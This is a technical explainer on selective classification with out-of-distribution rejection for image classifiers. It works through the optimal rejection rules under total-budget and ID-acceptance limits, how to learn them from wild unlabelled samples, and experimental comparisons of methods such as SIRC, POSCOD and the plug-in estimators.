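On a plot of e(x) against g(x), either rule separates accepted inputs from rejected ones with a straight line. The coefficient of g(x) sets the slope. Changing a total budget changes both the slope and the threshold, because λ appears in both.

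Two photographs show how the slope affects the ranking. Suppose again that one input in ten is OOD and c_fn is 0.1. The first photograph certainly shows a cat or a dog, but the classifier has a 45 percent chance of mislabelling it. The second has a 40 percent chance of being OOD, so g(x) is 6. If it is ID, the classifier has a 2 percent chance of mislabelling it.

| Photograph | e(x) | g(x) | v(x), total budget | s(x), 5% ID limit |
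|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry dog | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Possible fox | 0.02 | 6 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

Under the total budget, the blurry dog should be rejected first, because rejecting 100 photographs like it prevents 45 wrong answers, while rejecting 100 like the possible fox prevents 41. Under the ID limit, the possible fox should be rejected first, because only 60 of every 100 rejections like it count toward the limit.

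The two scores differ most for obvious outliers. As g(x) grows, v(x) levels off at c_fn/(1 − π_in), but s(x) keeps growing. An ID limit therefore ranks inputs that are certain to be outliers above all others whenever c_fn is positive, while a total budget gives them a fixed place in the ranking.

### Why β has no formula under a total budget

If a minimum total coverage replaces the ID limit, the best rule for Franc and colleagues' goal is still a line, but they find no formula for its slope.

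Let A be the ID acceptance rate. Under the ID limit, the company knows that A is 1 − κ before it starts. A total budget fixes only the weighted average of the ID and OOD acceptance rates, and many different values of A are compatible with the same average. The error rate on accepted ID inputs still has A as its denominator. Calculating how the goal changes when the rejector accepts slightly more inputs like x gives the multiple of g(x) as

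A[c_fn − λ(1 − π_in)]/(1 − c_fn)

Both A and λ depend on which inputs the rule accepts, which in turn depends on the slope. The company therefore has to solve for all of them together, using information about how e(x) and g(x) vary across the ID and OOD inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues' goal does not have A in a denominator, so A is no longer an unknown, but λ still is. They find λ by trying different values and checking how much of the budget each one uses.

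### Other limits that give the same kind of rule

The straight line also arises outside these two limits. In their 2023 paper, Franc and colleagues prove that it is optimal for the bounded TPR-FPR model, the bounded precision-recall model and the model with a fixed penalty for each outcome. Narasimhan and colleagues show that any cap on a weighted sum of the ID and OOD acceptance and rejection rates can also lead to a straight line.

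They also describe a limit on rejecting ID inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Rejecting x then uses (1 − e(x)) p_in(x) of the allowance instead of p_in(x). The extra term is proportional to e(x), so the boundary is still straight.

For the model with fixed penalties, Franc and colleagues give the whole rule explicitly. It rejects x when

e(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) [(1 − π_in)/π_in] g(x) > ε₁

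where ε₁ is the penalty for rejecting an ID input, ε₂ for answering an OOD input and ε₃ for rejecting an OOD input. Setting ε₁ and ε₃ both to λ π_in/(1 − c_fn), and ε₂ to the number of ID errors that one outlier is worth, turns this into the total-budget rule.

### When inputs tie

Sometimes no threshold on v(x) uses the budget exactly. On the four-group day, a 20 percent budget is enough to reject groups D and C and a third of group B. All the photographs in group B have a v(x) of 0.4, so the classifier accepts all of them if the threshold is just above 0.4 and rejects all of them if it is just below. The solution is to reject each one with probability one third.

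Narasimhan and colleagues allow only rejectors that always make the same decision on the same input. They argue that some rejection penalty achieves the target coverage when the densities and class probabilities vary continuously with x. Continuity is not quite enough, because v(x) could still be constant over a region of inputs. When no penalty achieves the target, they suggest using the one whose coverage comes closest.

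Franc and colleagues allow randomisation, which lets their rule meet an ID limit exactly for any distribution. They note that it makes no difference for most continuous inputs, because the probability of falling exactly on the boundary between accepting and rejecting is zero. It also makes no difference when each rejection has a fixed penalty, since accepting and rejecting a tied input then give the same expected loss. With limits on both the ID and OOD rejection rates, tied inputs may need different rejection probabilities, because rejecting them can add to the two rates in different proportions. If the number of possible inputs is finite, linear programming can find these probabilities.

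### Two older rules as special cases

If there are no OOD inputs, π_in is 1 and g(x) is zero everywhere. The rule then rejects x when e(x) is greater than λ/(1 − c_fn). This is Chow's rule, which applies a fixed threshold to the error probability.

A company that does not mind labelling outliers might set c_fn to zero and expect to get Chow's rule too. Under an ID limit it would, since β is then zero. Under a total budget, the rule becomes

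reject x when e(x) > λ[π_in + (1 − π_in) g(x)]

An input that looks OOD now needs a higher error probability before the classifier rejects it, because rejecting an actual outlier uses budget without preventing any mistake the company counts. With outliers present, the total-budget rule reduces to Chow's only when λ(1 − π_in) equals c_fn, so that the benefit of rejecting an outlier matches the penalty for the budget it uses.

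At the other extreme, c_fn = 1 means that ID errors do not matter. The rule then rejects x when

g(x) > λ π_in/[1 − λ(1 − π_in)]

This is density-ratio rejection, the optimal rule for OOD detection. When c_fn is 1, the optimal rule under the ID limit also ranks inputs by g(x), so the two limits can differ only in the cutoff for rejection.

### Why confidence alone can fail

Many systems reject the inputs with the lowest maximum softmax probability. Even if those probabilities are exactly right for ID inputs, this rule uses e(x) but ignores g(x).

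Narasimhan and colleagues show what can go wrong in open-set classification, where the outliers belong to a class that was missing from the training data. Suppose the missing class is foxes. Let P(y | x) be the probability of each class when foxes are included. For cats and dogs, a classifier trained without foxes learns

P_in(y | x) = P(y | x)/[1 − P(fox | x)]

| Photograph | P(cat) | P(dog) | P(fox) | Highest probability when trained without foxes |
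|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Photographs 1 and 2 get the same confidence, although photograph 2 is about nine times as likely to show a fox. Photograph 3 almost certainly shows a fox too, but any confidence threshold that rejects it also rejects photograph 1.

If the only goal is to detect foxes, the best rule rejects x when P(fox | x) exceeds some threshold t. For a given photograph, this is the same as rejecting when the classifier's highest probability is at least

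max P(y | x)/(1 − t)

where the maximum is over cats and dogs. The usual method rejects when confidence is too low, but this rule rejects when it is too high for that photograph. The more likely a fox is, the more the classifier has to inflate the probabilities of cat and dog to make them sum to one. This does not mean that high confidence is generally a sign of an outlier, because the threshold also varies with the photograph.

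Narasimhan and colleagues also claim that, for any fixed confidence threshold, there is a distribution on which it gives different decisions from the best rule. Their proof swaps "accept" and "reject". It also assigns the missing class the same probability for every input, which changes that class's overall share and therefore the optimal threshold.

A small change to the example avoids both problems. Suppose cats and dogs are equally likely for every photograph, so the classifier's confidence is always 0.5. Suppose half the photographs almost certainly show foxes and the other half almost certainly do not. Any confidence threshold accepts all the photographs or rejects them all, but the best rule rejects only the likely foxes.

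The same failure can occur when no class is missing. In another example from Narasimhan and colleagues, two classes follow bell curves along a line and outliers are spread evenly along it. If the curves are centred at −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the classifier is least confident at 0, where ID inputs are common. Its confidence is above 99.99 percent at 6, where ID inputs are extremely rare. A confidence rule would therefore reject ID inputs near 0 and accept an outlier at 6.

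Replacing the softmax probability with the largest raw output, or with the gap between the two highest probabilities, does not solve the problem, because neither score contains information about the OOD distribution. Using g(x) alone is also insufficient, because it does not distinguish a clear photograph of a dog from a blurry one if both are equally typical of the training data.

Heng and Soh prove that the highest softmax probability is an optimal score when the classifier is calibrated, meaning that classes given a probability of 80 percent are correct 80 percent of the time. This result does not justify confidence-based rejection here, because it requires the confidence to match the chance of a correct answer on each input. A classifier calibrated on cats and dogs becomes overconfident when foxes are added, because every answer it gives for a fox is wrong. Calibration also only describes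 averages, so even if a confidence of 0.67 were right on average for all photographs that receive it, the classifier still could not separate photographs 1 and 2.

### Why multiplying the two scores is not optimal

Xia and Bouganis designed a method called Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) to use both kinds of information. It combines a confidence score with a second score s₂(x), which should be lower for OOD inputs. If the confidence score is the highest softmax probability, SIRC rejects the inputs with the largest values of

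e(x) × [1 + exp(−k(s₂(x) − m))]

The constants k and m come from ID data. Xia and Bouganis suggest setting m three standard deviations below the mean of s₂(x), and k to one divided by the standard deviation. The factor in square brackets is then about 1.05 when s₂(x) is at its mean, 2 when it is three standard deviations below and 21 when it is six below.

For typical ID inputs, SIRC therefore ranks almost entirely by confidence. But because it multiplies the two parts, a very small e(x) can cancel strong evidence that an input is OOD. Suppose a photograph of a car has an s₂(x) six standard deviations below the mean, and the classifier is 99 percent sure that it shows a cat. Its score is 0.01 × 21, or 0.21. A blurry dog with an average s₂(x) and an error probability of 0.4 scores 0.42, so SIRC rejects the dog first. Under the optimal rule, a large enough g(x) alone can justify rejecting the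 car if the outlier cost is high enough for the budget.

Using the exact density ratio in the second factor would not make the product optimal in general. With c_fn at 0.1 and one input in ten OOD, consider the error probability at which the total-budget rule starts to reject an input:

| Price λ | If g(x) = 0 | If g(x) = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

As g(x) goes from 0 to 3, the required error probability falls by half at the higher price and by more than three quarters at the lower price. If a method multiplies e(x) by a factor that depends only on g(x), the proportional fall must be the same at every price, so the method could match the optimal rule for one of these budgets but not both.

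Franc and colleagues find that the best score is also a sum when the limit is on ID rejections. Both results assume that e(x) and g(x) are exact. With a poor substitute for the density ratio, adding the scores is no longer guaranteed to be better than multiplying them.

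## How can the rule be learned without labelled outliers?

The company can estimate the error probability e(x) from its labelled cats and dogs alone, but not the density ratio g(x), which also depends on the OOD distribution. Narasimhan and colleagues write that one can hardly expect ready access to that distribution, since its inputs are supposed to be unlike anything in the training data.

The company could collect pictures of cars and foxes and train on those. Katz-Samuels and colleagues see two drawbacks. The collection may not resemble the outliers that customers send, and someone has to remove any cats and dogs from it by hand. They use a wild sample instead, which is a set of unlabelled inputs recorded while a classifier is in use. It costs almost nothing, but it mixes outliers with ID inputs in an unknown proportion:

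P_mix = π_mix P_in + (1 − π_mix) P_out

Here π_mix is the ID share of the wild sample. It can differ from π_in, the ID share in deployment, for example if the company recorded the sample in a different season.

### Treating the whole wild sample as outliers

Katz-Samuels and colleagues want to accept as few OOD inputs as possible while rejecting at most a fraction κ of ID inputs. They replace P_out with P_mix in this objective, so training pushes the rejector to reject as much of the wild sample, including the cats and dogs in it, as the ID limit allows.

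This gives the same answer as training on clean outliers. The acceptance rate on the wild sample is

P_mix(r(x) = 0) = π_mix P_in(r(x) = 0) + (1 − π_mix) P_out(r(x) = 0)

Rejecting more inputs never raises the OOD acceptance rate, so some optimal rejector rejects as many ID inputs as the limit allows. For that rejector, the first term is π_mix(1 − κ), and both terms are as low as the limit allows. Any rejector with the lowest wild acceptance rate must therefore also have the lowest OOD acceptance rate.

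Suppose the wild sample is the day of 1,000 photographs in four groups, and the ID limit is 5 percent. Rejecting group D and 45 photographs from group B rejects 105 photographs in total. Rejecting group D and 90 percent of group C rejects 141. Both options reject 45 ID photographs, so the extra 36 in the second option must be outliers. The company can find the better option by counting rejections, without knowing which photographs are outliers.

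A neural network cannot learn directly from counts, because a small change in its weights usually leaves the counts unchanged. Katz-Samuels and colleagues replace the counts with smooth functions of the Energy score. They use the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds penalties to the training loss when the network exceeds a limit. After each pass through the data, the algorithm increases a penalty's weight if the network still exceeds the limit by more than a tolerance. In their experiments the ID limit is 5 percent and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, so the penalty's weight stops growing once the smoothed ID rejection rate is below 10 percent.

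Learning becomes harder when outliers are rare. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a bound on the excess OOD error that is proportional to 1/(1 − π_mix), where 1 − π_mix is the OOD share of the wild sample. The factor is 2 when half the sample is OOD and 20 when 5 percent is. If the sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, the company needs four times as many labelled and wild inputs to keep the same bound when the OOD share halves. In one of their tests, with 95 percent of ID inputs accepted, the share of OOD inputs accepted rose from 45 to 62 percent as the OOD share of the wild sample fell from 50 to 5 percent. Their experiments did not rely on wild samples alone, because they also used known outliers for validation.

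### Why this fails under a total budget

The argument above relies on a fixed ID rejection rate. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that a total budget does not fix this rate, so the substitution no longer works.

If the wild sample has the same mixture as deployment, a classifier that uses its whole budget accepts a fraction 1 − b of it, whichever inputs it rejects. Replacing P_out with P_mix in the goal therefore turns the outlier term into the constant c_fn(1 − b). This leaves only the ID errors to minimise, as if the company had set c_fn to zero.

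On the four-group day, a 15 percent budget would then go entirely to rejecting group B, as it did when the outlier cost was very low. Rejecting groups C and D would also remove 150 photographs from the wild sample but would prevent fewer ID errors.

A wild sample with a different mixture does not solve the problem. When the classifier uses the whole budget,

P_mix(r(x) = 0) = constant + (1 − π_mix/π_in) P_out(r(x) = 0)

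If the wild sample is 45 percent ID and deployment is 90 percent ID, accepted outliers count half as much as the company intended. If the wild sample has a larger ID share than deployment, the coefficient is negative and accepting more outliers improves the score.

The wild sample still contains the information the company needs. Rearranging the formula for the wild acceptance rate gives

P_out(r(x) = 0) = [P_mix(r(x) = 0) − π_mix P_in(r(x) = 0)]/(1 − π_mix)

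The company can measure P_mix(r(x) = 0) on the wild sample and P_in(r(x) = 0) on its own cats and dogs, so the only unknown is π_mix.

An ID limit also requires π_mix, the ID share of the wild sample, if the goal includes ID errors, as it does for Franc and colleagues. Replacing P_out with P_mix would multiply the effect of the outlier cost by 1 − π_mix, which is one tenth if the wild sample is 90 percent ID. Katz-Samuels and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the classifier's errors separately.

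### Combining existing scores

Narasimhan and colleagues propose two ways to approximate the optimal rule. Both are plug-in estimators, which put estimates into the rule as if they were exact.

The first is a black-box method, which uses existing scores and trains on ID data only. It rejects x when

(1 − c_fn)[1 − s_sc(x)] + [c_fn − λ(1 − π_in)]/s_ood(x) > λ π_in

The confidence score s_sc(x) stands in for the highest class probability. The OOD score s_ood(x) stands in for p_in(x)/p_out(x), so its reciprocal replaces g(x). In the experiments, s_sc(x) is the highest softmax probability. The experiments used two versions of s_ood(x), both of which Xia and Bouganis had used in SIRC. One is the sum of the absolute values of the network's internal features.

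Such scores are not density ratios. An ordinary OOD detector only needs a score that ranks inputs well, but this rule adds a weighted reciprocal of the score to an error probability, so the score's scale matters too. Suppose a score is 50 for a typical dog and 20 for a car, giving reciprocals of 0.02 and 0.05. With c_fn at 0.1, one input in ten OOD and λ at 0.4, their difference has the same effect as 0.2 percentage points of error probability, so the method would reject almost entirely by confidence. Dividing the score by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged but raise the effect to 20 percentage points. SIRC avoids this problem by dividing its second score by that score's standard deviation on ID data.

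The method also needs more than ID data after training. To find the λ that uses the budget, the company has to know how often the rejector would reject inputs in deployment. It could measure this rate with unlabelled recent inputs alone. Narasimhan and colleagues instead tune λ on a mixture of ID and OOD images and assume that the share of ID inputs in deployment is known.

### Learning the ratio from a wild sample

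The second method, which they call loss-based, learns the density ratio. If the company had clean outliers, it would train a network to minimise the sum of three averages:

- the usual classification loss on ID inputs
- log(1 + exp(−s(x))) on ID inputs
- log(1 + exp(s(x))) on OOD inputs

The first average trains the cat-or-dog classifier. The other two train an extra output, s(x), to be high for ID inputs and low for OOD inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues call this a decoupled loss because no term uses both the class scores and s(x), although one network can compute both.

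For a given x, the last two averages contribute

p_in(x) log(1 + exp(−s)) + p_out(x) log(1 + exp(s))

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives exp(−s) = p_out(x)/p_in(x), which is g(x). A perfectly trained s(x) therefore provides the density ratio on the correct scale, unlike most existing scores.

The company has a wild sample instead of clean outliers, so it uses that in the third average. The quantity exp(−s(x)) then estimates a different ratio:

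w(x) = p_mix(x)/p_in(x) = π_mix + (1 − π_mix) g(x)

Solving for g(x) gives the correction:

g(x) = [w(x) − π_mix]/(1 − π_mix)

Narasimhan and colleagues estimate π_mix from certified inliers, which are inputs that could not have come from the OOD distribution. For these inputs, g(x) is zero and w(x) equals π_mix. The company can therefore estimate π_mix by averaging exp(−s(x)) over photographs that plainly show a cat or a dog.

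Suppose the wild sample is 90 percent ID. A plain photograph of a dog has a w(x) of 0.9, and an odd photograph has a w(x) of 1.7. The table shows how the estimate of π_mix affects g(x).

| Photograph | w(x) | g(x) if π_mix is taken as 80% | g(x) at the true 90% | g(x) if π_mix is taken as 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dog | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Odd photograph | 1.7 | 4.5 | 8 | 15 |

Underestimating the share as 80 percent halves the difference between the two photographs' density ratios. With a rejection penalty of 0.4, c_fn at 0.1 and one deployed input in ten OOD, the optimal rule rejects the odd photograph whatever its error probability. With the underestimated share, the photograph's ratio comes out as 4.5, and the rule rejects it only if its error probability is above 0.1. Overestimating the share by 5 points nearly doubles the odd photograph's ratio and makes the plain dog's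 ratio negative, which is impossible for a density ratio. The closer π_mix is to 1, the more a given error in it changes the estimated ratios, because the correction divides by 1 − π_mix.

The choice of certified inliers therefore matters. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest either prototypical examples or a random subset of ID data, and in their experiments they hold out 5 percent of the ID test set. But a random ID input is a certified inlier only if no outlier could look like it. In the four-group example, a random sample of cats and dogs includes some from group C, where w(x) is 1.62 instead of 0.9. The average of w(x) over all ID photographs is 0.94, so the estimated g(x) for group C is 11.3 when it should be 7.2.

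Averaging p_mix(x)/p_in(x) over the ID distribution adds up the probability that P_mix assigns to inputs that can be ID. In the worst case, all the outliers look like possible ID inputs, so the average is 1 whatever the true share. Random ID images may be adequate if the outliers are pictures of house numbers, but if the outliers are foxes among dogs, the company should choose images that are clearly dogs.

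### One training run for every budget

The decoupled loss contains neither the budget nor λ, so the company can train the network once, then build a rejector for each of many values of λ and measure how much of the budget each one uses. Narasimhan and colleagues choose the rejector with the lowest value of the penalised objective among those within the budget.

With exact estimates and c_fn at 0.1, the search on the four-group day would look like this:

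| λ | Groups rejected | Overall rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | D | 6% |
| 0.5 | D and C | 15% |
| 0.3 | D, C and B | 30% |

The company would choose λ = 0.5 for a 15 percent budget. If the reviewer later has time for twice as many photographs, the company can change λ to 0.3 without retraining.

Narasimhan and colleagues also describe a coupled loss, which treats "reject" as an additional class. Its training weights depend on the penalties for rejecting ID inputs and accepting outliers, and those penalties depend on λ. Changing λ therefore changes the loss, so the search for λ is no longer a quick step after training.

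The search needs the deployed ID share π_in because the rule depends on it. If the wild sample comes from current deployment, the estimate of π_mix can also be used for π_in. Narasimhan and colleagues also suggest inspecting logged data.

### How good the estimates have to be

Narasimhan and colleagues prove a regret bound, which limits how much worse a plug-in rejector can be than the optimal one. They measure both by the penalised loss, which adds up accepted ID errors, accepted outliers and ID rejections with weights that sum to one. The excess loss is at most

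4 × E[Σ_y |P_in(y | x) − P̂_in(y | x)| + |p_in(x)/(p_in(x) + p_out(x)) − ŝ_ood(x)/(1 + ŝ_ood(x))|]

Hats mark estimates, and E averages over an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs. The first part is the total error in the class probabilities. The second is the error in the probability that x is ID, assuming ID and OOD inputs are equally common.

If both errors shrink to zero, the plug-in rejector's loss approaches the optimum. The bound is much less informative for estimates of ordinary quality. If each error averages 0.05, the bound is 0.4, for a loss that ranges from 0 to 1. An appendix states different constants, and its proof omits a term for errors in the class probabilities, but the constant of 4 still holds when the term is restored.

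The bound applies at fixed costs, so it does not guarantee that the rejector stays within the budget. Errors in the estimates can change how many inputs exceed the threshold, so the company has to check the rejection rate on new inputs.

A second result bounds each of the two estimation errors by a constant times the square root of the corresponding excess training loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds its lowest possible value. To halve the bound, training must therefore reduce the excess loss to a quarter of its value. This result assumes clean outliers. With a wild sample, the correction also multiplies any error in w(x) by 1/(1 − π_mix), which is 10 if one wild input in ten is OOD.

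### POSCOD

Franc and colleagues use a wild sample and set a limit on ID rejections. Their method, POSCOD (plug-in estimate of the optimal SCOD strategy), trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled ID data, then a second classifier to tell whether an input came from the labelled sample or the wild one.

Suppose the labelled and wild samples are the same size and 90 percent of the wild sample is ID. The odds that an ordinary photograph of a dog came from the wild sample rather than the labelled one are then 0.9 to 1, so the probability that it came from the labelled sample is 1/1.9, or about 53 percent. No photograph can have a higher probability than this, because even the most typical ID inputs are common in the wild sample.

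An ordinary sigmoid, the function that usually turns a score into a probability, can rise all the way to 1. Franc and colleagues replace it with a corrected sigmoid:

P(labelled sample | x) = 1/(1 + |a| + exp(t(x)))

Here t(x) is a linear function of the network's features. The number a is learned with it, and it sets the ceiling at 1/(1 + |a|). If wild inputs make up a fraction π_U of the two samples combined, the estimated OOD share of the wild sample is

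1 + |a| − |a|/π_U

In the example, a is 0.9 and π_U is 0.5, so the formula gives 1 + 0.9 − 1.8 = 0.1. The company does not need any certified inliers.

The method instead needs the corrected sigmoid to have the right shape. Franc and colleagues prove that the shape is exact when the features of ID and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with the same covariance, because g(x) is then the exponential of a linear function. The shape may also fit other distributions, but Franc and colleagues say users should check this by experiment.

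The OOD distribution also must not be a mixture that contains the ID distribution. Suppose a tenth of the "outliers" were drawn from the same distribution as the company's cats and dogs. The wild sample would look the same as one with fewer outliers and more ID inputs, so no method could recover the true share of outliers from the two samples.

Franc and colleagues criticise earlier methods for using the ordinary sigmoid, which is correct only if the wild sample contains nothing but outliers. This error matters most when the detector is a linear function of fixed features, as in their ImageNet experiments, where they train only the last layer. A more flexible network can learn an s(x) that levels off by itself. The loss-based method of Narasimhan and colleagues uses certified inliers to estimate the OOD share, although Franc and colleagues say that earlier methods do not estimate it.

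POSCOD computes a density ratio by taking the odds that x is from the wild sample, adjusting them for the sizes of the two samples, and dividing by the estimated OOD share. This gives 9 for the plain dog and 17 for the odd photograph, whose true ratios are 0 and 8. Both values are too high by 9, but adding the same amount to every ratio only moves the threshold.

POSCOD then adds β times this value to e(x) and sets the threshold so that the classifier accepts the required fraction of ID data. It does not use the OOD share in deployment. If it overestimates the OOD share of the wild sample as 20 percent, the difference between the two photographs falls from 8 to 4. The classifier may then reject the wrong inputs, but a threshold set on ID data can still keep the ID rejection rate at 5 percent.

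The same constant error would matter under a total budget, because λ then determines both the threshold and the multiple of g(x). Changing λ to correct one would also change the other.

The published algorithm sets the threshold using the same labelled sample that trained the classifier. Networks are often more confident on their training data than on new inputs, so the threshold could be too low and reject more than 5 percent of new cats and dogs. The company can avoid this by keeping some labelled photographs out of training and using them to set the threshold.

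### What ID data alone cannot provide

Franc and colleagues prove that the whole rule cannot be learned from labelled ID data alone without assumptions about the distributions. Learning it this way would be convenient because labelled ID data is much easier to get than a matching wild sample.

The theorem uses the standard definition of probably approximately correct (PAC) learnability. With enough ID examples, an algorithm must come as close as desired to both the best achievable risk and the required ID acceptance rate, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The number of examples it needs must not depend on the ID distribution, the OOD distribution or the OOD share. According to the theorem, no algorithm can meet these requirements if it has at least two different rejectors to choose from.

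A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose 5 percent of the company's cats and dogs are photographed at night and another 5 percent through a window, and the classifier is equally accurate on both. The ID limit is 5 percent. The outliers could be either all foxes photographed at night or all foxes photographed through a window.

The labelled cats and dogs are the same in both worlds, so the classifier cannot learn from them which photographs to reject, however many it has. If it rejects all the night photographs, it accepts no foxes in the first world and every fox in the second. If it rejects half of each kind, it accepts half the foxes in both. Any rejector within the limit accepts at least half the foxes in one of the worlds, even though each world has a rejector within the limit that accepts none.

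The theorem concerns an ID limit, but the difficulty remains under a total budget. ID data cannot even show what fraction of all inputs a given rejector would reject, because that depends on how many outliers arrive and where they fall in the input space.

The black-box method of Narasimhan and colleagues is consistent with this result. Their regret bound shows that the rejector is good if the OOD score is close to the density ratio, but by the theorem, ID data alone cannot guarantee that closeness. An OOD score built from ID data therefore relies on an assumption about outliers, such as that they produce smaller internal features than ID inputs do. This assumption may hold for some outliers, such as cars, but not for others, such as foxes.

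A black-box method can still be the better choice when the wild sample is misleading. The sample contains past outliers, and the company may later receive different ones. In tests where the training and test outliers came from different datasets, Narasimhan and colleagues found that their black-box methods often did better than the loss-based one.

### Does a total budget need clean outliers?

Franc and colleagues claim that learning the best classifier under a total coverage limit "requires clean OOD samples", while their own formulation, which uses an ID limit, does not. They see this as one advantage of an ID limit, and refer to Narasimhan and colleagues for details of the coverage version.

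That work does not support the claim, because the loss-based method uses a wild sample and certified inliers.

| Method | Data for training | How it obtains the OOD share of the wild sample | How it meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz-Samuels and colleagues | Labelled ID data and a wild sample | Does not need it | Penalties during training |
| Narasimhan and colleagues, black-box | Labelled ID data | Uses no wild sample | Search over λ on a mixture like that in deployment |
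| Narasimhan and colleagues, loss-based | Labelled ID data, a wild sample and certified inliers | Average of w(x) over the certified inliers | Search over λ on a mixture like that in deployment |
| Franc and colleagues, POSCOD | Labelled ID data and a wild sample | Ceiling of the corrected sigmoid | Threshold set on ID data |

The best rule under a total budget depends on OOD rates, as Franc and colleagues say. But once the company knows π_mix, it can calculate any rejector's OOD acceptance rate from its wild and ID acceptance rates. It can measure the overall rejection rate directly, by counting rejections among unlabelled deployed inputs.

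Either way of estimating the OOD share can work with either limit. The corrected sigmoid could provide the density ratio for a total budget if the company subtracts the constant that POSCOD leaves in, which it can calculate from the estimated share. Certified inliers could replace the corrected sigmoid under an ID limit.

The claim more accurately describes how researchers ran their experiments. Narasimhan and colleagues tuned λ on samples of ID and OOD images in known proportions. A company could tune λ on unlabelled inputs, but they would have to come from the mixture that the classifier will receive. POSCOD can set its threshold without any such sample, which is an advantage of the ID limit.

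## How well have these methods performed in experiments?

Narasimhan et al. and Franc et al. each found that their own rule did better than earlier ones on standard collections of photographs. Each group measured success with a metric that matches its own limit, so their results are hard to compare.

### Two ways to measure success

A classifier makes fewer mistakes when it may reject more inputs. Both research groups therefore vary the rejection limit over its whole range, plot the remaining risk, and report the area under the curve, where smaller is better.

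Narasimhan and colleagues use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AUC-RC). The horizontal axis is the share of all test inputs that the classifier rejects. The vertical axis is the joint risk:

[(1 − c_fn) × accepted ID errors + c_fn × accepted OOD inputs] / all accepted inputs

Franc and colleagues measure performance by the area under the SCOD risk–true positive rate curve (AuSRT), which plots SCOD risk against the minimum ID acceptance rate. SCOD risk is the weighted sum of ID error rate and OOD acceptance rate that their rule minimises.

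For the four-group day, with c_fn at 0.5, the two risks are as follows.

| Groups rejected | Share of all photographs rejected | Joint risk | Share of cats and dogs accepted | SCOD risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.9% | 100% | 54.3% |
| D | 6% | 6.2% | 100% | 24.3% |
| D and C | 15% | 3.9% | 94.4% | 3.9% |
| D, C and B | 30% | 0.5% | 77.8% | 0.5% |

Rejecting group D uses 6 percent of the total budget but none of the ID allowance, because the group contains no cats or dogs. Doubling the number of outliers would change the AUC-RC but not the AuSRT.

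A rule has an advantage on the measure that matches its own limit. In the earlier example with equal weights for both kinds of mistake, the total-budget rule rejected the blurry dog before the possible fox, which scores better on AUC-RC. The ID-limit rule rejected the possible fox first, which scores better on AuSRT.

AuSRT and AUC-RC also have different scales. Suppose half the inputs are OOD, c_fn is 0.75, and both the classifier and the OOD detector are perfect. The AuSRT is then 0, but the AUC-RC is 0.115, because any budget below 50 percent forces the classifier to accept some OOD inputs. If the same classifier rejected inputs at random, its AUC-RC would be 0.375.

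Both areas give a 5 percent limit no more weight than a 95 percent limit, although few companies would buy a classifier that rejects 95 percent of its inputs. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) also reports areas for only the low-coverage part of the curve, for uses such as medical diagnosis where low risk matters more than answering often. The photograph company would need the area for the high-coverage part.

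Both measures compare methods at rejection or acceptance rates calculated on the test images, so neither shows whether a threshold chosen in advance would stay within its limit.

### Results under a total budget

Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 56-layer network, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Half of each test set was OOD, and c_fn was 0.75. The table gives the AUC-RC for tests in which the outliers in the wild sample were random images from outside the test collections.

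| Test outliers | Plain confidence | SIRC, residual score | Black-box, L1 score | Black-box, residual score | Loss-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.318 | 0.270 | 0.223 | 0.204 | 0.289 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.308 | 0.305 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.325 | 0.289 | 0.226 | 0.234 | 0.243 |
| LSUN-R (LSUN, resized) | 0.392 | 0.387 | 0.294 | 0.296 | 0.187 |
| Texture | 0.350 | 0.355 | 0.241 | 0.461 | 0.249 |

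The L1 score, described earlier, is the sum of absolute feature values. The residual score measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the directions in which ID features mainly vary.

One of the three plug-in methods (the last three columns) has the lowest area in every row, and it also beats six methods that the table leaves out. On house numbers, the black-box method scored 0.204, while SIRC, using the same residual score, scored 0.270. This difference is much larger than the uncertainty over five runs, which was at most 0.02 for either method.

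But the best plug-in method varies from row to row, and a company would have to choose one before it knew what its outliers looked like. The residual version was the best on house numbers and the worst on textures, where it scored 0.461. Random rejection would have done better on textures unless the network mislabelled more than two thirds of the ID images.

The residual score caused this failure. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random outlier as more suspicious than a random ID input, so guessing gives 0.5. The residual black-box method had an AUROC of 0.963 on house numbers but only 0.432 on textures. SIRC used the same misleading score but did about as well as plain confidence, because it multiplies that score by the error probability. The black-box method adds the two, so a bad OOD score can outweigh a good confidence score.

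In a second series of tests, the outliers in the wild sample came from the same collection as the test outliers but made up only 10 percent of the sample. In the main results, the loss-based method had the lowest area on five of seven collections, and the black-box L1 method did on the other two. An appendix also reports results on three of the collections for ODIN, an older detector that alters the image slightly and rescales the network's outputs. On OpenImages, one of the three, ODIN scored 0.217, lower than the best plug-in method's 0.222.

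For ImageNet, Narasimhan and colleagues used a pretrained 101-layer network and no outliers in training. The residual black-box method beat every other method on five of eight collections of outliers. On photographs of faces, for example, it scored 0.145 and SIRC scored 0.178. It did worse than SIRC on the other three. On one of these, ImageNet-O, it scored 0.378, about what random rejection would give.

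The L1 version did worse than plain confidence on all eight collections. In an appendix experiment with 200 ImageNet classes and a different network, it did worse on all twelve. SIRC with the same L1 score stayed close to plain confidence in both sets of tests. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their rule often does worse than SIRC when the density ratio estimates are inaccurate. The unadjusted scale of the L1 score may also partly explain the L1 version's poor results.

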